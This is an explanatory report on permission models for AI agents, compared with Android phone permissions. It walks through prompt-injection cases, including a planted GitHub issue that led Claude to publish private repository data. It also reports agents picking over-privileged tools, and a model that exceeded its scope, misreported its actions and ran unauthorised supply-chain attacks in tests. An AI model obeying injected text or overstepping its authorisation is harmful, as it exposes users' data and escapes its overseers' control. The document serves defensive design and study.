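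Wang and colleagues identified 11 types of permission problem from 135 discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 199 bugs in open-source projects. Some came from the later restrictions. For example, one app's Bluetooth scanning stopped working on Android 10 because scanning now required permission to use location in the background. The permission requirements for 22 functions changed between Android 6.0 and 7.0, and 6,284 apps on the code-sharing site GitHub used those functions. Phone manufacturers also made their own changes. The researchers tested three tools for finding these problems, and all three missed many real ones and raised many false alarms.

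## What each permission model protects against when an agent holds the permissions

Phone permissions mainly protect users from app developers. Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) explain in *Permission Re-Delegation* that smartphone systems treat every app as potentially malicious. An agent's supplier could be greedy or malicious too, but an agent can also do damage when its supplier is honest, because someone else's text misled it or because it made a mistake.

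### Behaviour that nobody fixes in advance

A developer finishes an app's code before the user installs it, but an agent's behaviour depends on text it receives while running, as Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. An agent may summarise one email correctly and then try to empty the mailbox after reading the next, even though its code and permissions have not changed.

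Kim and colleagues compare this with an old software weakness, where an attacker could send a program data and have it run as code. Processors can now mark areas of memory as data only, which usually prevents the attack. Language models have no equivalent way to separate an email's text from the user's instructions. By default, an agent can also call any of its tools at any time, even just after reading an attacker's message.

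Under Android's permission model, an app that uses a permission it holds is behaving properly. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard to agents, defining privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. If the user asked only for a reply, deleting a message would count as escalation, even if the agent had permission to delete. This definition is close to what users care about, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum is often unknown in advance. A permission system can therefore only approximate it.

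### One attack under four permission models

In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email. Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to delete other messages in the mailbox, and the agent tries to follow them. Whether it can delete the messages depends on its permissions.

With install-time permissions, the agent receives every permission on its list when the user sets it up. A general mail assistant would probably have permission to delete, because some users want help clearing out old mail, so an attack that gets the agent to delete mail would succeed. A supplier could instead offer an assistant that only reads and replies, and leave deletion off the list. The attack would fail however badly the model behaved, but the user would have to delete unwanted mail without the agent's help.

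With first-use permissions, as on current phones, protection depends on whether the user has already allowed the action. If the agent has never deleted anything, the user sees a prompt and can refuse. If the user allowed deletion last month to clear out newsletters, the agent still has that permission and deletes the messages without asking. A new user is therefore better protected than someone who has used the agent for a year.

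With task-scoped permissions, the newsletter grant ended when that task did. The agent can now read and send, but it needs a new grant to delete. Software that decides based on the user's original request could refuse the grant, since replying does not require deletion. If the user decides, the attack succeeds only if they approve. But if the user had asked the agent to answer the email and then clear out old newsletters, the agent would legitimately have permission to delete, and the attacker could make it delete the wrong messages.

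Per-action approval can catch that case too, because the user approves each tool call before it runs. Zhu and colleagues describe Claude as working this way with tools that users connected themselves. It showed the function and details of every call. A user who sees that the agent is about to delete a message from their bank can stop it, even if deletion is part of the task. Approval doesn't protect a user who has stopped reading the prompts.

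The same differences apply to other threats. The table assumes that the software enforces each grant correctly.

| Threat | Install-time | First-use | Task-scoped | Per-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier asks for too much** | User can only accept or reject the whole list | User can refuse one permission | Excess stays out if someone independent works out what the task needs | User can refuse an unnecessary action |
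| **Injection needs a new permission** | Blocked, but a broad list leaves few permissions to add | User sees a prompt | Blocked, or user sees a prompt | User sees a prompt |
| **Injection stays within granted permissions** | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped, but there is less to misuse | Stopped if the user notices |
| **Agent overreaches without an attacker** | Stopped only outside the list | Prompt only if the permission is new | Stopped outside the task's permissions | Stopped if the user notices |
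| **Permissions are dangerous together** | A reviewer can spot them on the list | They build up one prompt at a time | Fewer combinations, but some tasks need all the parts | Each action may look harmless alone |
| **User approves by mistake** | Lasts until the user removes the agent | Lasts until the user revokes it | Ends with the task | Affects one action, but there are many chances to make a mistake |

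In the email example, a user who wants the reply sent might mistakenly let the agent delete messages too, because MiniScope's second prompt requests both permissions together. Zhu and colleagues assume in their security guarantee that users make legitimate decisions about permissions, which is a large assumption given how people handled permission lists on phones. Task-scoped permission limits how long a mistaken grant lasts, but an agent can delete messages in seconds, and ending the grant will not restore them.

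### Confused deputies on phones and in agents

The email attack is a new form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own permissions for their purposes. The sender of the email cannot delete anything in the user's mailbox, but the agent can, so the sender gets the agent to do it.

Felt and colleagues studied the Android form of this problem, which they call permission re-delegation. It occurs when an app with a permission performs a protected task for an app without it. In Android's Settings app, for example, when the user pressed certain buttons, one part of the app sent a message to another part, which turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off. The second part accepted the same messages from any other app, so an app without the necessary permissions could get Settings to switch on GPS tracking. Android allowed this because the app it checked,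 Settings, had permission.

The researchers examined 16 apps that came with Android 2.2 and 856 popular ones from the Android Market. Of these 872 apps, 320 (37%) had both sensitive permissions and a part that other apps could contact, usually without the user seeing anything. These apps were at risk, but not necessarily vulnerable. To find out whether attacks were possible, the researchers looked more closely at the built-in apps. They exploited 15 vulnerabilities in five of the 16, and their search tool probably missed others.

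Neither a better permission list nor a prompt at first use would have prevented these attacks, because the user had good reason to trust Settings with its permissions. Confused deputies also persisted after Android moved to runtime permissions. *FReD*, a tool for finding apps that could reach files through Android's system services, identified 12 on three devices running Android 10.

Felt and colleagues proposed that the operating system reduce an app's permissions after the app receives a message from a less privileged one. If Settings acted on a message from an app that was not allowed to control the GPS receiver, Settings could not control it either. This stopped all the attacks the researchers had found, although they expected some apps would have to request more permissions to keep working.

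The same rule would make an email agent almost useless. A stranger who writes to the user has no permissions in the user's mailbox, so an agent could no longer reply after reading the stranger's email. On Android, the weakness was a part of the app that should not have accepted messages from other apps, and Google could fix it, but an email agent has to act on what strangers write.

Kim and colleagues try to keep the protection without losing so much usefulness. Their system, Prompt Flow Integrity, uses a separate agent with restricted permissions to process untrusted text. The main agent receives a reference to the text instead of reading it directly. In tests on two sets of simulated tasks, no attacks succeeded. On one set, AgentDojo, the system scored about 56% on a combined measure of usefulness and security, up from 28% for an ordinary agent, but there were still many tasks it did not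 complete safely.

### Attacks that need no new permission

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an email that tells an agent to forward the user's password-reset messages to an attacker and then delete them. An agent working on a reply already has permission to read and send email. Task-scoped permissions can therefore stop the deletion but not the forwarding, which is worse for the user. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not guarantee protection against this kind of attack, in which the agent uses a permitted tool with different details.

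A narrower grant that let the agent send mail only to the person it is answering might not protect the user, because that person may be the attacker. The attacker could use the hidden text to tell the agent to include the user's latest bank statement in the reply. The agent would still be sending one message to the permitted address, as the user requested. Limiting what the agent can read would help more. If it could open only the email it was answering, it would have no bank statement to copy. Gmail's permission to view messages is not that narrow.

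Some attacks contain no instruction to disobey the user. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide, whose commands download and run the attacker's software. The task requires searching the web and running commands, so the agent's permissions are correct. With per-action approval, the user would see each command, but someone who asked an agent to install a program may not be able to tell a safe command from a harmful one.

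Narrowing an agent's permissions limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent the injection. In Yu and colleagues' mail test, an expired permission could block the attacker's message, but the model still tried to send it. With task-scoped permissions, an attacker can misuse only what the current task needs, which may be very little for a calendar query and a lot for a reply to an email.

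### Why combinations of permissions matter

The forwarding attack works only if the agent can access private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker has no way to influence an agent that reads private files but never sees outside text. If the agent reads both but cannot send anything out, the attacker may still mislead it but will not receive the files.

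Permission prompts are poorly suited to this problem because they deal with each permission separately. A user might let an agent read documents in March, search the web in April and send messages in May, each for a sensible reason. No prompt would show that the third permission had completed the combination. Android users faced a milder version of this problem with the messaging app that could read contacts and had internet access. Ji and colleagues also describe how one Android app could obtain a user's Gmail login details and pass them to another app that could send them over the internet. Checking each app's permissions separately would miss this.

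Some of the ways an agent can send out data are hard to recognise. Willison points out that a tool can leak information by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click, because the address can contain stolen data. An agent without permission to send email may therefore still be able to send data to an attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

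- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, Meta says the agent needs supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as communication. In the email-deletion attack, no data leaves the mailbox, so the attack does not need the full trifecta, but Meta's rule still applies to it.

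Meta uses an imaginary email assistant to show the choices. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, or it could work without access to any private data. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Only the draft check works for a user who wants to answer strangers from their own mailbox. The rule therefore identifies the risk, but someone still has to read what the agent is about to send. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

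An agent with only two of the properties can also cause harm. For example, one that reads public web pages and can post to public websites could spread spam for an attacker without accessing private data. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, meant to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection. It lists spam, agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve.

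Expiry dates only partly separate the three properties. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that information stays in an agent's context, the text the model works from, after the permission to read it has ended. If an agent reads a confidential contract, loses access to the file, and then opens an attacker's web page, it can still reveal the contract. Yu and colleagues' measure would show no excess permissions at any step, as long as the agent needed each permission when it had it.

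*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes keeping a record of the risky properties an agent has had since the session began and refusing any permission that would complete the set. The software would clear the record only when it discarded the agent's context. This is stricter than Meta's rule, which would let an agent browse the web first and open internal systems later, provided it lost the ability to communicate. The stricter version is simpler to enforce but would block some safe sequences of work. The paper does not measure how often that would happen.

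### Overreach without an attacker

Ji and colleagues assume that agents do not exceed their task unless an attacker prompts them to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests behaviour that this assumption leaves out. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 simulated tasks in areas such as healthcare, databases and coding. In each task, the agent can choose from six tools, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones. Any of the six can complete the task.

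In one task, the agent must change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database and bypass those checks. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call would succeed. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

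Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. When GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool, it was usually after limited tools had failed. It chose one immediately in five tasks, after one limited tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

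These percentages do not measure how often agents overreach in normal use. The researchers built the errors into the tasks and made sure that a safer tool would always work, which real tools do not guarantee. A person whose first two attempts failed might also look for another way. But a real service that is down for maintenance would create much the same situation, and an agent with a standing grant could respond by bypassing a safety check, even with no attacker involved.

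The agents were allowed to use all six tools, so checking their permissions would not have stopped them. A task-scoped grant covering only the three limited tools would have stopped them, but someone would first have had to know that those tools were enough for the task.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after this training. A Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This is a small test of one training method, but the result makes sense, since a request to update an employee's manager is not harmful even if the agent uses more privileges than it needs to carry it out. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, and reduced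 Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models and added a note to every tool's description, giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In the best case, this halved the rate of over-privileged choices, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. Notes in the same format about response time did not have this effect, so the privilege information seems to have mattered.

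With most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until each limited tool had failed once. The benchmark does not count that as over-privileged, even though retrying a limited tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege helped more. With the best combination of model and prompt, agents completed 51.1% of tasks without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. In almost half the tasks, they still used a powerful tool or did not complete the task, and nothing prevented an agent from ignoring the notes. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend the notes as a low-overhead addition to enforcement.

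The same tension between persistence and permission affected a commercial release in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also did not always report accurately what it had done, which makes it harder for a user to notice afterwards that it exceeded its permissions.

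Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles. This resembles the ToolPrivBench results, in which agents overreached more after a tool failed. But these are OpenAI's descriptions of its own tests, and they do not establish how often the model exceeded its scope.

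The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6.1 was based, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack, for example by trying to add malicious code to open-source software, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, so the rates do not apply directly to the product people use.

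In some runs, the model attacked simulated targets after the institute had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A permission checker with the same list could have blocked those actions regardless of the model's reasoning, if the checker covered every route to the targets.

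## Broad standing grants that agents still receive

A permission checker can only hold an agent to the permissions someone has given it. Agents that work with online accounts usually get their permissions when the user connects the account and then keep them, much as early Android apps kept the permissions they got at installation.

### Connecting an account

Most services connect agents through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in a user's account without having the password. The agent's maker first decides which scopes to request, as an Android developer did in the manifest. When the user connects the agent, its software sends them to the service's sign-in page with the list of scopes. The service shows the scopes on a consent page and, if the user accepts, issues an access token for them. The agent's software stores the token and sends it with every later request. The service checks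 that the token covers the operation but does not ask the user again.

According to Anthropic, a user connects Gmail to Claude by picking it from a directory of connectors, signing in to Google and granting the permissions. Claude can then search the user's email in any conversation where the connector is on. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users to review the requested permissions before approving them, as Google once hoped people would do on the installation page.

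Some services are more flexible. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* says that users can edit the scopes a program requests and grant it less access, so developers should be prepared for this. It adds that the granted scopes are normally identical to the requested ones.

The agent's own software may also ask for approval before it acts, independently of the service. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's settings can include "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some apps and accounts, "Allow all actions". Claude's Google connectors need the user's approval for each action by default. Anthropic says that in Auto mode, actions can run without approval unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. It also says the check can miss risky actions.

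However, these controls do not narrow the token. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the settings control how ChatGPT uses an account but do not change the provider's permissions. If a user picks "Always ask", the agent may ask before every deletion, but Gmail would still accept a deletion from anyone who had the token. The user depends on the agent's maker to enforce its settings correctly.

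A connector cannot give an agent more access than the user has. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* quotes Anthropic's assurance that Claude "mirrors your existing permissions". This limit protects a colleague's private files but does little to protect the user's own mailbox, where the user can do everything.

### Permissions that connectors did not need

In December 2025, Zhu and colleagues published a small audit of the connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. For each connector, they recorded the scopes it requested during setup and the tools it offered. They then used MiniScope to compute the narrowest scopes that would support all those tools. They compared the requested scopes with the narrowest ones by counting methods, the individual operations that a service lets programs call, such as listing or deleting messages.

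| Connector | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: needed | Claude: requested | Claude: needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gmail** | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| **Google Calendar** | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| **Google file service** | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| **Notion** | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| **Dropbox** | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine configurations were over-privileged. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete emails and events, although ChatGPT advertised them as read-only. Its Dropbox connector could also see who shared files with whom. Claude also described its file access as read-only, but an optional scope allowed it to modify and delete files. The paper's table lists the file service as Google Storage, but its text calls it Google Drive.

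Anthropic and OpenAI both requested access to all 32 methods that the researchers counted for Notion, a note-taking service. Claude's tools needed nearly all of this access, but ChatGPT's did not, so a request that is reasonable for one agent can be excessive for another.

The size of a gap is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, since one extra method that deletes files matters more than ten that read settings. The audit also used a lenient standard. Like Stowaway's test of Android apps, it counted a permission as needed if any of the connector's tools required it. Claude's Gmail connector passed with 32 permitted methods, but someone who asks Claude to find one message needs only a few of them. Comparing permissions with the needs of a single task would probably have revealed excess in all nine.

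### Connectors that can now write

Both companies have since expanded what their connectors can do. According to OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026), apps can write back to services including Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook and Dropbox. Android Authority reports that Claude can now send emails in Gmail and manage files in Drive, whereas before it could only summarise messages. Users can still ask to review an email before Claude sends it.

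The audit's figures therefore describe older products. Permission to change emails was excessive when ChatGPT only read them, but it may be necessary now. An agent can stop being over-privileged without losing any access if its maker adds tools that use the extra permissions, so someone who only wants summaries is no safer than before.

Since 28 August 2026, ChatGPT users have also been able to connect several Google accounts at once, so a personal and a work inbox can be available in the same conversation. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) notes that the Gmail and Calendar permissions OpenAI requests go well beyond reading. A prompt injection in a personal email could then direct ChatGPT to access work messages, even though neither connection looks unusual by itself.

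Some makers divide the request. xAI's agent, Grok, always asks for permission to read Google Calendar events, but it asks for permission to create, change and delete them only when someone enables the tools that write. Mistral publishes the Gmail scopes its agent requests and the purpose of each one, which is similar to what Hong and colleagues had proposed for phone apps. However, a user who goes straight to Google's consent page may never see Mistral's explanation.

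### One token for every GitHub repository

Programmers store code on GitHub in public and private repositories. An agent can reach them through the GitHub MCP Server, which offers GitHub's functions as tools under the Model Context Protocol. The user can authorise this with a personal access token, a kind of password they create in GitHub's settings.

Older, "classic" tokens are usually given a scope called repo, which allows full access to public and private repositories, including reading and changing code. It also extends to some of an organisation's projects and team memberships. No scope gives read-only access to private code. One version of GitHub's setup guide for the server nevertheless lists repo under "minimum scopes", beside advice to grant only necessary permissions.

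Parkinson and colleagues work out what this means for a user who asks an agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. The task requires two tools for reading that repository. With a classic repo token, the agent has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. In their example, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool worked in every repository, the agent would have about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task would need two.

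GitHub (2022) introduced a narrower alternative, the fine-grained token. The user can limit it to particular repositories and set most of its more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read and write. A token that can only read issues in one repository would provide almost exactly the access needed for the summary.

The next task might be to repair a build, the automated process that turns code into a working program, and the agent would then need to change code. The task after that might involve another repository. Each time, the user would have to change the token or create a new one, and GitHub allows only 50 fine-grained tokens per user. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens whenever possible but lists jobs they cannot do, such as contributing to a public project that the user does not belong to or working across several organisations. A programmer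 who does either still needs a classic token.

GitHub (2026) has changed how the server treats each kind of authorisation. With a classic token, the server now hides tools that the token's scopes do not allow. This avoids failed calls, but a token with the repo scope still gives access to the same repositories. With a fine-grained token, the agent sees every tool, and GitHub rejects calls that the token does not permit. With OAuth, the server can request more scopes from the user when a tool needs them. This is much closer to just-in-time permission, but the scope requested for private code may still be repo, which would give the agent more access than it needs.

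### A public issue that exposed private data

Two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed what an attacker could do with this access in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025). They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a demonstration GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Anyone can post an issue in a public repository, so the researchers posted one with hidden instructions for the agent.

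The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted one, followed its instructions and collected information from the private repositories. It put this information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public Pacman repository. Anyone could now read the user's private project names, salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, so the user had several chances to stop the attack. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but it did not measure how many. Its report describes one successful attack and gives no success rate, and the company sells tools to prevent such attacks. The design problem is still real, because the server's code had no bug and GitHub correctly accepted every call, since the token permitted it.

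Summarising public issues, unlike answering an email, requires neither private data nor the ability to send anything out. A read-only token limited to the one public repository would have blocked the attack both when Claude tried to open the private repositories and when it tried to create the pull request.

Invariant Labs suggests a rule that lets the agent use only one repository per session. This stops an agent working in one repository from reading private data in another, without requiring a new token for each task, but it blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other.

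GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode that hides content in public repositories from the agent if its author doesn't have permission to change the code there. This would have kept the planted issue from reaching Claude, but it would also have hidden genuine bug reports from strangers, which are often the issues a project's owner wants summarised. Users can also choose which tools the server offers. With only the tools for reading files and issues, Claude could still have opened the private repositories, but it would have had no GitHub tool for publishing their contents.

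### Agents that operate the phone itself

An agent on a phone can work without a connector by using other apps the way a person does. On Android, the broadest way to allow this is the accessibility permission, which exists for screen readers and other aids for people with disabilities. Once the user turns it on in the phone's settings, the agent can read what other apps display, and tap and type in them.

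This one grant gives an agent access to almost every app on the phone. An agent that lacks permission to read contacts could open the Contacts app and read them from the screen. When an agent taps "Buy" in a shopping app, the app has no token or scope to check and may treat the tap as the user's. Roesner and colleagues' access buttons would have rejected the agent's tap because they accepted only physical input. A screen reader needs to work in every app, but an agent booking a taxi needs access to only one or two.

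On both Android and iOS, developers can also give other software narrower access by offering particular actions for it to call. Android 16 introduced this as AppFunctions. Apple's version, App Intents, makes an app's actions available to Siri and to Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. Each call is for a specific operation, such as creating a note, so the system can allow it and still refuse others. But an agent can use only the actions that developers have chosen to offer. For everything else, an agent on Android may fall back on controlling the screen, while iOS gives outside apps no general permission to control one another's screens.

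### Why makers ask for so much

An agent's maker has to choose scopes before knowing what users will request. Microsoft describes how broad grants also build up inside companies. A team gives an agent a broad role for reading data because this is quick and the job seems harmless. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds write access, again more than necessary, and nobody narrows the role afterward. Teams also grant administrator rights to get a trial working, then leave them in place.

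People gave software overly broad permissions before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run automatically when code changes. The study found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed, even though a script's author knows in advance what it will do.

Services can also leave makers with little choice of scopes. Zhu and colleagues counted 81 methods but only five scopes for Google Storage, compared with 247 methods and 84 scopes for Slack, the workplace messaging service. Even Slack's scopes mostly limit the type of action, so an agent that may send a message can usually send it to anyone in the workspace. Scope names can also mislead. Google Calendar's scope for reading only public events sounds narrower than its scope for reading events, but it permits more methods.

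Coarse scopes help explain the GitHub token's broad access, but they cannot explain the six over-privileged connectors. From the same scopes available to OpenAI and Anthropic, MiniScope selected a narrower set that still supported every tool.

Convenience is a more likely reason there. A maker that adds a feature needing a new scope has to send users back to the consent page, where some will refuse or give up. Requesting the scope at the start avoids this, just as requesting a long list of permissions at install once helped Android developers avoid interrupted updates. ChatGPT's connectors had permission to change emails while OpenAI still advertised them as read-only, and OpenAI later added tools that write. This is consistent with convenience as the reason, but the audit did not establish why either company chose its scopes.

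Defaults can widen a grant without anyone deciding to widen it. In Claude Tag, a product for organisations, an administrator can connect Google services through a form with an optional field for scopes. If the administrator leaves it empty, the connector requests cloud-platform, a general scope for Google's cloud services, according to Anthropic. The first credential added for a service through the main connectors page is also active in every workspace and channel Anthropic lets Claude work in, unless the administrator narrows it before saving. For email and documents, Google adds a check by requiring an administrator to list the same scopes in its console before it issues a token. But an administrator who follows the instructions and leaves the field empty will enter the broad scope there too.

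## Working out the smallest set of permissions for a task

Once a user has made a request, software can try to work out a smaller set of permissions than the agent's maker chose in advance. To do this, it has to translate a sentence such as "Move Thursday's meeting to Friday and tell everyone" into the scopes that the calendar and mail services accept, each of which allows certain operations.

Someone or something therefore has to decide which operations the task needs, in this case finding the event, changing its date and sending a message. Ordinary software can then find exactly the narrowest permissions that allow those operations, mostly by looking them up. Choosing the operations is harder because it means interpreting what the user wants. Surapani and colleagues point out that planning steps, retrieved documents and details written by the model can come between the user's request and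 the call a service receives.

Researchers have tried to work out the smallest set of permissions from the agent's plan, from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and from a written task combined with a company's rules.

### Computing permissions from the agent's plan

In MiniScope, the agent first lists the tool calls it expects to make. For each service, a program called a solver then finds the smallest set of scopes that allows all the listed calls to that service. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have.

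The solver first needs a hierarchy of scopes, from narrow to broad. MiniScope builds it from each service's public documentation, which lists the methods that each scope allows. It places scope A below scope B if B allows everything that A allows and more. It ignores the scopes' names, which can be misleading. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that Outlook's Mail.Read is not below Mail.ReadWrite in the hierarchy, although its name suggests that it would be.

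Granting the narrowest scope that allows each planned call produces the smallest set of permissions if there is only one route through the hierarchy to each method. It can grant too much when methods are available by more than one route, as 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar are.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately can give an agent more permissions than necessary. Suppose a task needs methods a and c. Scope P allows a and b, while scope Q allows a, c and d. P is the narrowest scope for a, and Q is the only scope for c, so the agent gets both scopes and can use all four methods. Q alone would cover the task and allow only three, because it leaves out b.

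MiniScope finds the best combination by solving an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), adding over every scope v

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 for every planned call i, adding over the scopes v for which subtree(v) ∩ S(i) ≠ ∅

The symbols have these meanings:

- **v** is a scope that the service offers.
- **x(v)** is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it does not.
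- **cost(v)** is the number of methods that scope v allows.
- **S(i)** is the set of scopes that the documentation accepts for call i.
- **subtree(v)** is scope v together with every scope below it in the hierarchy.

The condition means that each planned call needs at least one granted scope that allows it, either directly or through a narrower scope it includes.

In the example, P has a weight of 2 and Q has a weight of 3. Method a requires x(P) + x(Q) ≥ 1, and method c requires x(Q) ≥ 1. The solver must therefore select Q, which also satisfies the condition for a. Adding P would raise the total weight from 3 to 5, because the formula counts method a once for each scope, so the solver selects Q alone.

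The result also depends on what the user has approved before, because MiniScope keeps existing permissions fixed and looks for the smallest addition. If the user once chose "Always allow" for P, the same task leaves the agent with both P and Q, and so with all four methods. This is more than the task needs, even though the solver added as little as possible.

Counting methods is also a crude way to measure privilege. A scope with three methods, one of which deletes mail, counts as less privilege than a scope with four methods that only read it. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different measure, such as one that gives deletion more weight, but they did not investigate which measures work best.

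### The solver compared with language models

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, each offering between 32 and 247 methods. Because real users' requests are private, they had a language model generate about 2,600 requests. Some needed one call, and others needed several across different services. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the agent's running time, not counting the time a user would spend answering approval prompts.

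The researchers also asked five language models available in 2025 to choose the scopes. Each model received the agent's plan, the list of methods that each scope allowed, and an instruction to follow least privilege. The table shows the average over-privilege ratio, which is the number of methods a model's choice allowed divided by the number the solver's choice allowed. A ratio of 1 means the model's choice allowed no more methods than the solver's.

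| Model | One service, one call | One service, several calls | Several services |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |

The solver's choices allowed about 30 methods on average, so a ratio of 1.12 means three or four unnecessary methods, and 2.19 means about 36. The three commercial models matched the solver's choice 70 to 83% of the time, while the two open models, Qwen and Llama, matched it 20 to 34% of the time.

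Most of the difficulty came from overlapping scopes. The models made few or no mistakes on single calls to Dropbox, where each method belongs to one group of permissions. On services with deeper hierarchies, such as Google Calendar and Google Drive, error rates could exceed 40% even for a single call. The models sometimes chose scopes that were too narrow rather than too broad, particularly for Outlook tasks with several calls. The researchers blame Outlook's confusing scope names.

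The researchers judged the models by the solver's own definition of the smallest set, so the solver could not lose this comparison. The models also received a finished plan, so the results do not measure how well they understand a user's request. The results still show that a model is a poor choice for matching calls to scopes when a solver can do it exactly. On tasks across several services, an agent took about 5 seconds with MiniScope and 20 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. Using GPT-5 also cost about six cents more per request. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to read a long list of scopes that the solver can search almost instantly.

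MiniScope's main weakness is that it bases permissions on a plan written by the agent it is meant to protect the user from. If hidden text leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the solver will work out the smallest set of permissions that includes deletion. This happened with the film-night email, when MiniScope requested permission to send and delete messages, which was correct for the revised plan but more than the user's request needed. Even without an attacker, an agent can plan to use a powerful tool when a limited one would do. In either case, MiniScope depends on the user to notice that the permissions are excessive.

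### Writing a policy before the agent reads anything else

Software can avoid relying on the agent's plan by setting limits before an attacker can influence them. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a policy generator receives the user's request, the documentation for the available tools, and other information the developer trusts. The generator then writes a policy, a set of rules for what the agent may do during that task.

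Ordinary software checks each of the agent's proposed actions against the policy. If the policy does not allow an action, the agent receives the reason and can propose something else or ask the user to confirm. For the film-night email, the policy might allow the agent to read the message and send a reply, but not to delete anything. The instruction to delete would arrive after the policy was in place.

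In Conseca, a language model still has to write the policy. It may misunderstand the request, but its input does not include the attacker's email. Zhu and colleagues object that an instruction such as "follow least privilege" does not guarantee that a model will do so. This criticism is fair, but MiniScope has a similar problem one step earlier, because a language model writes its plan.

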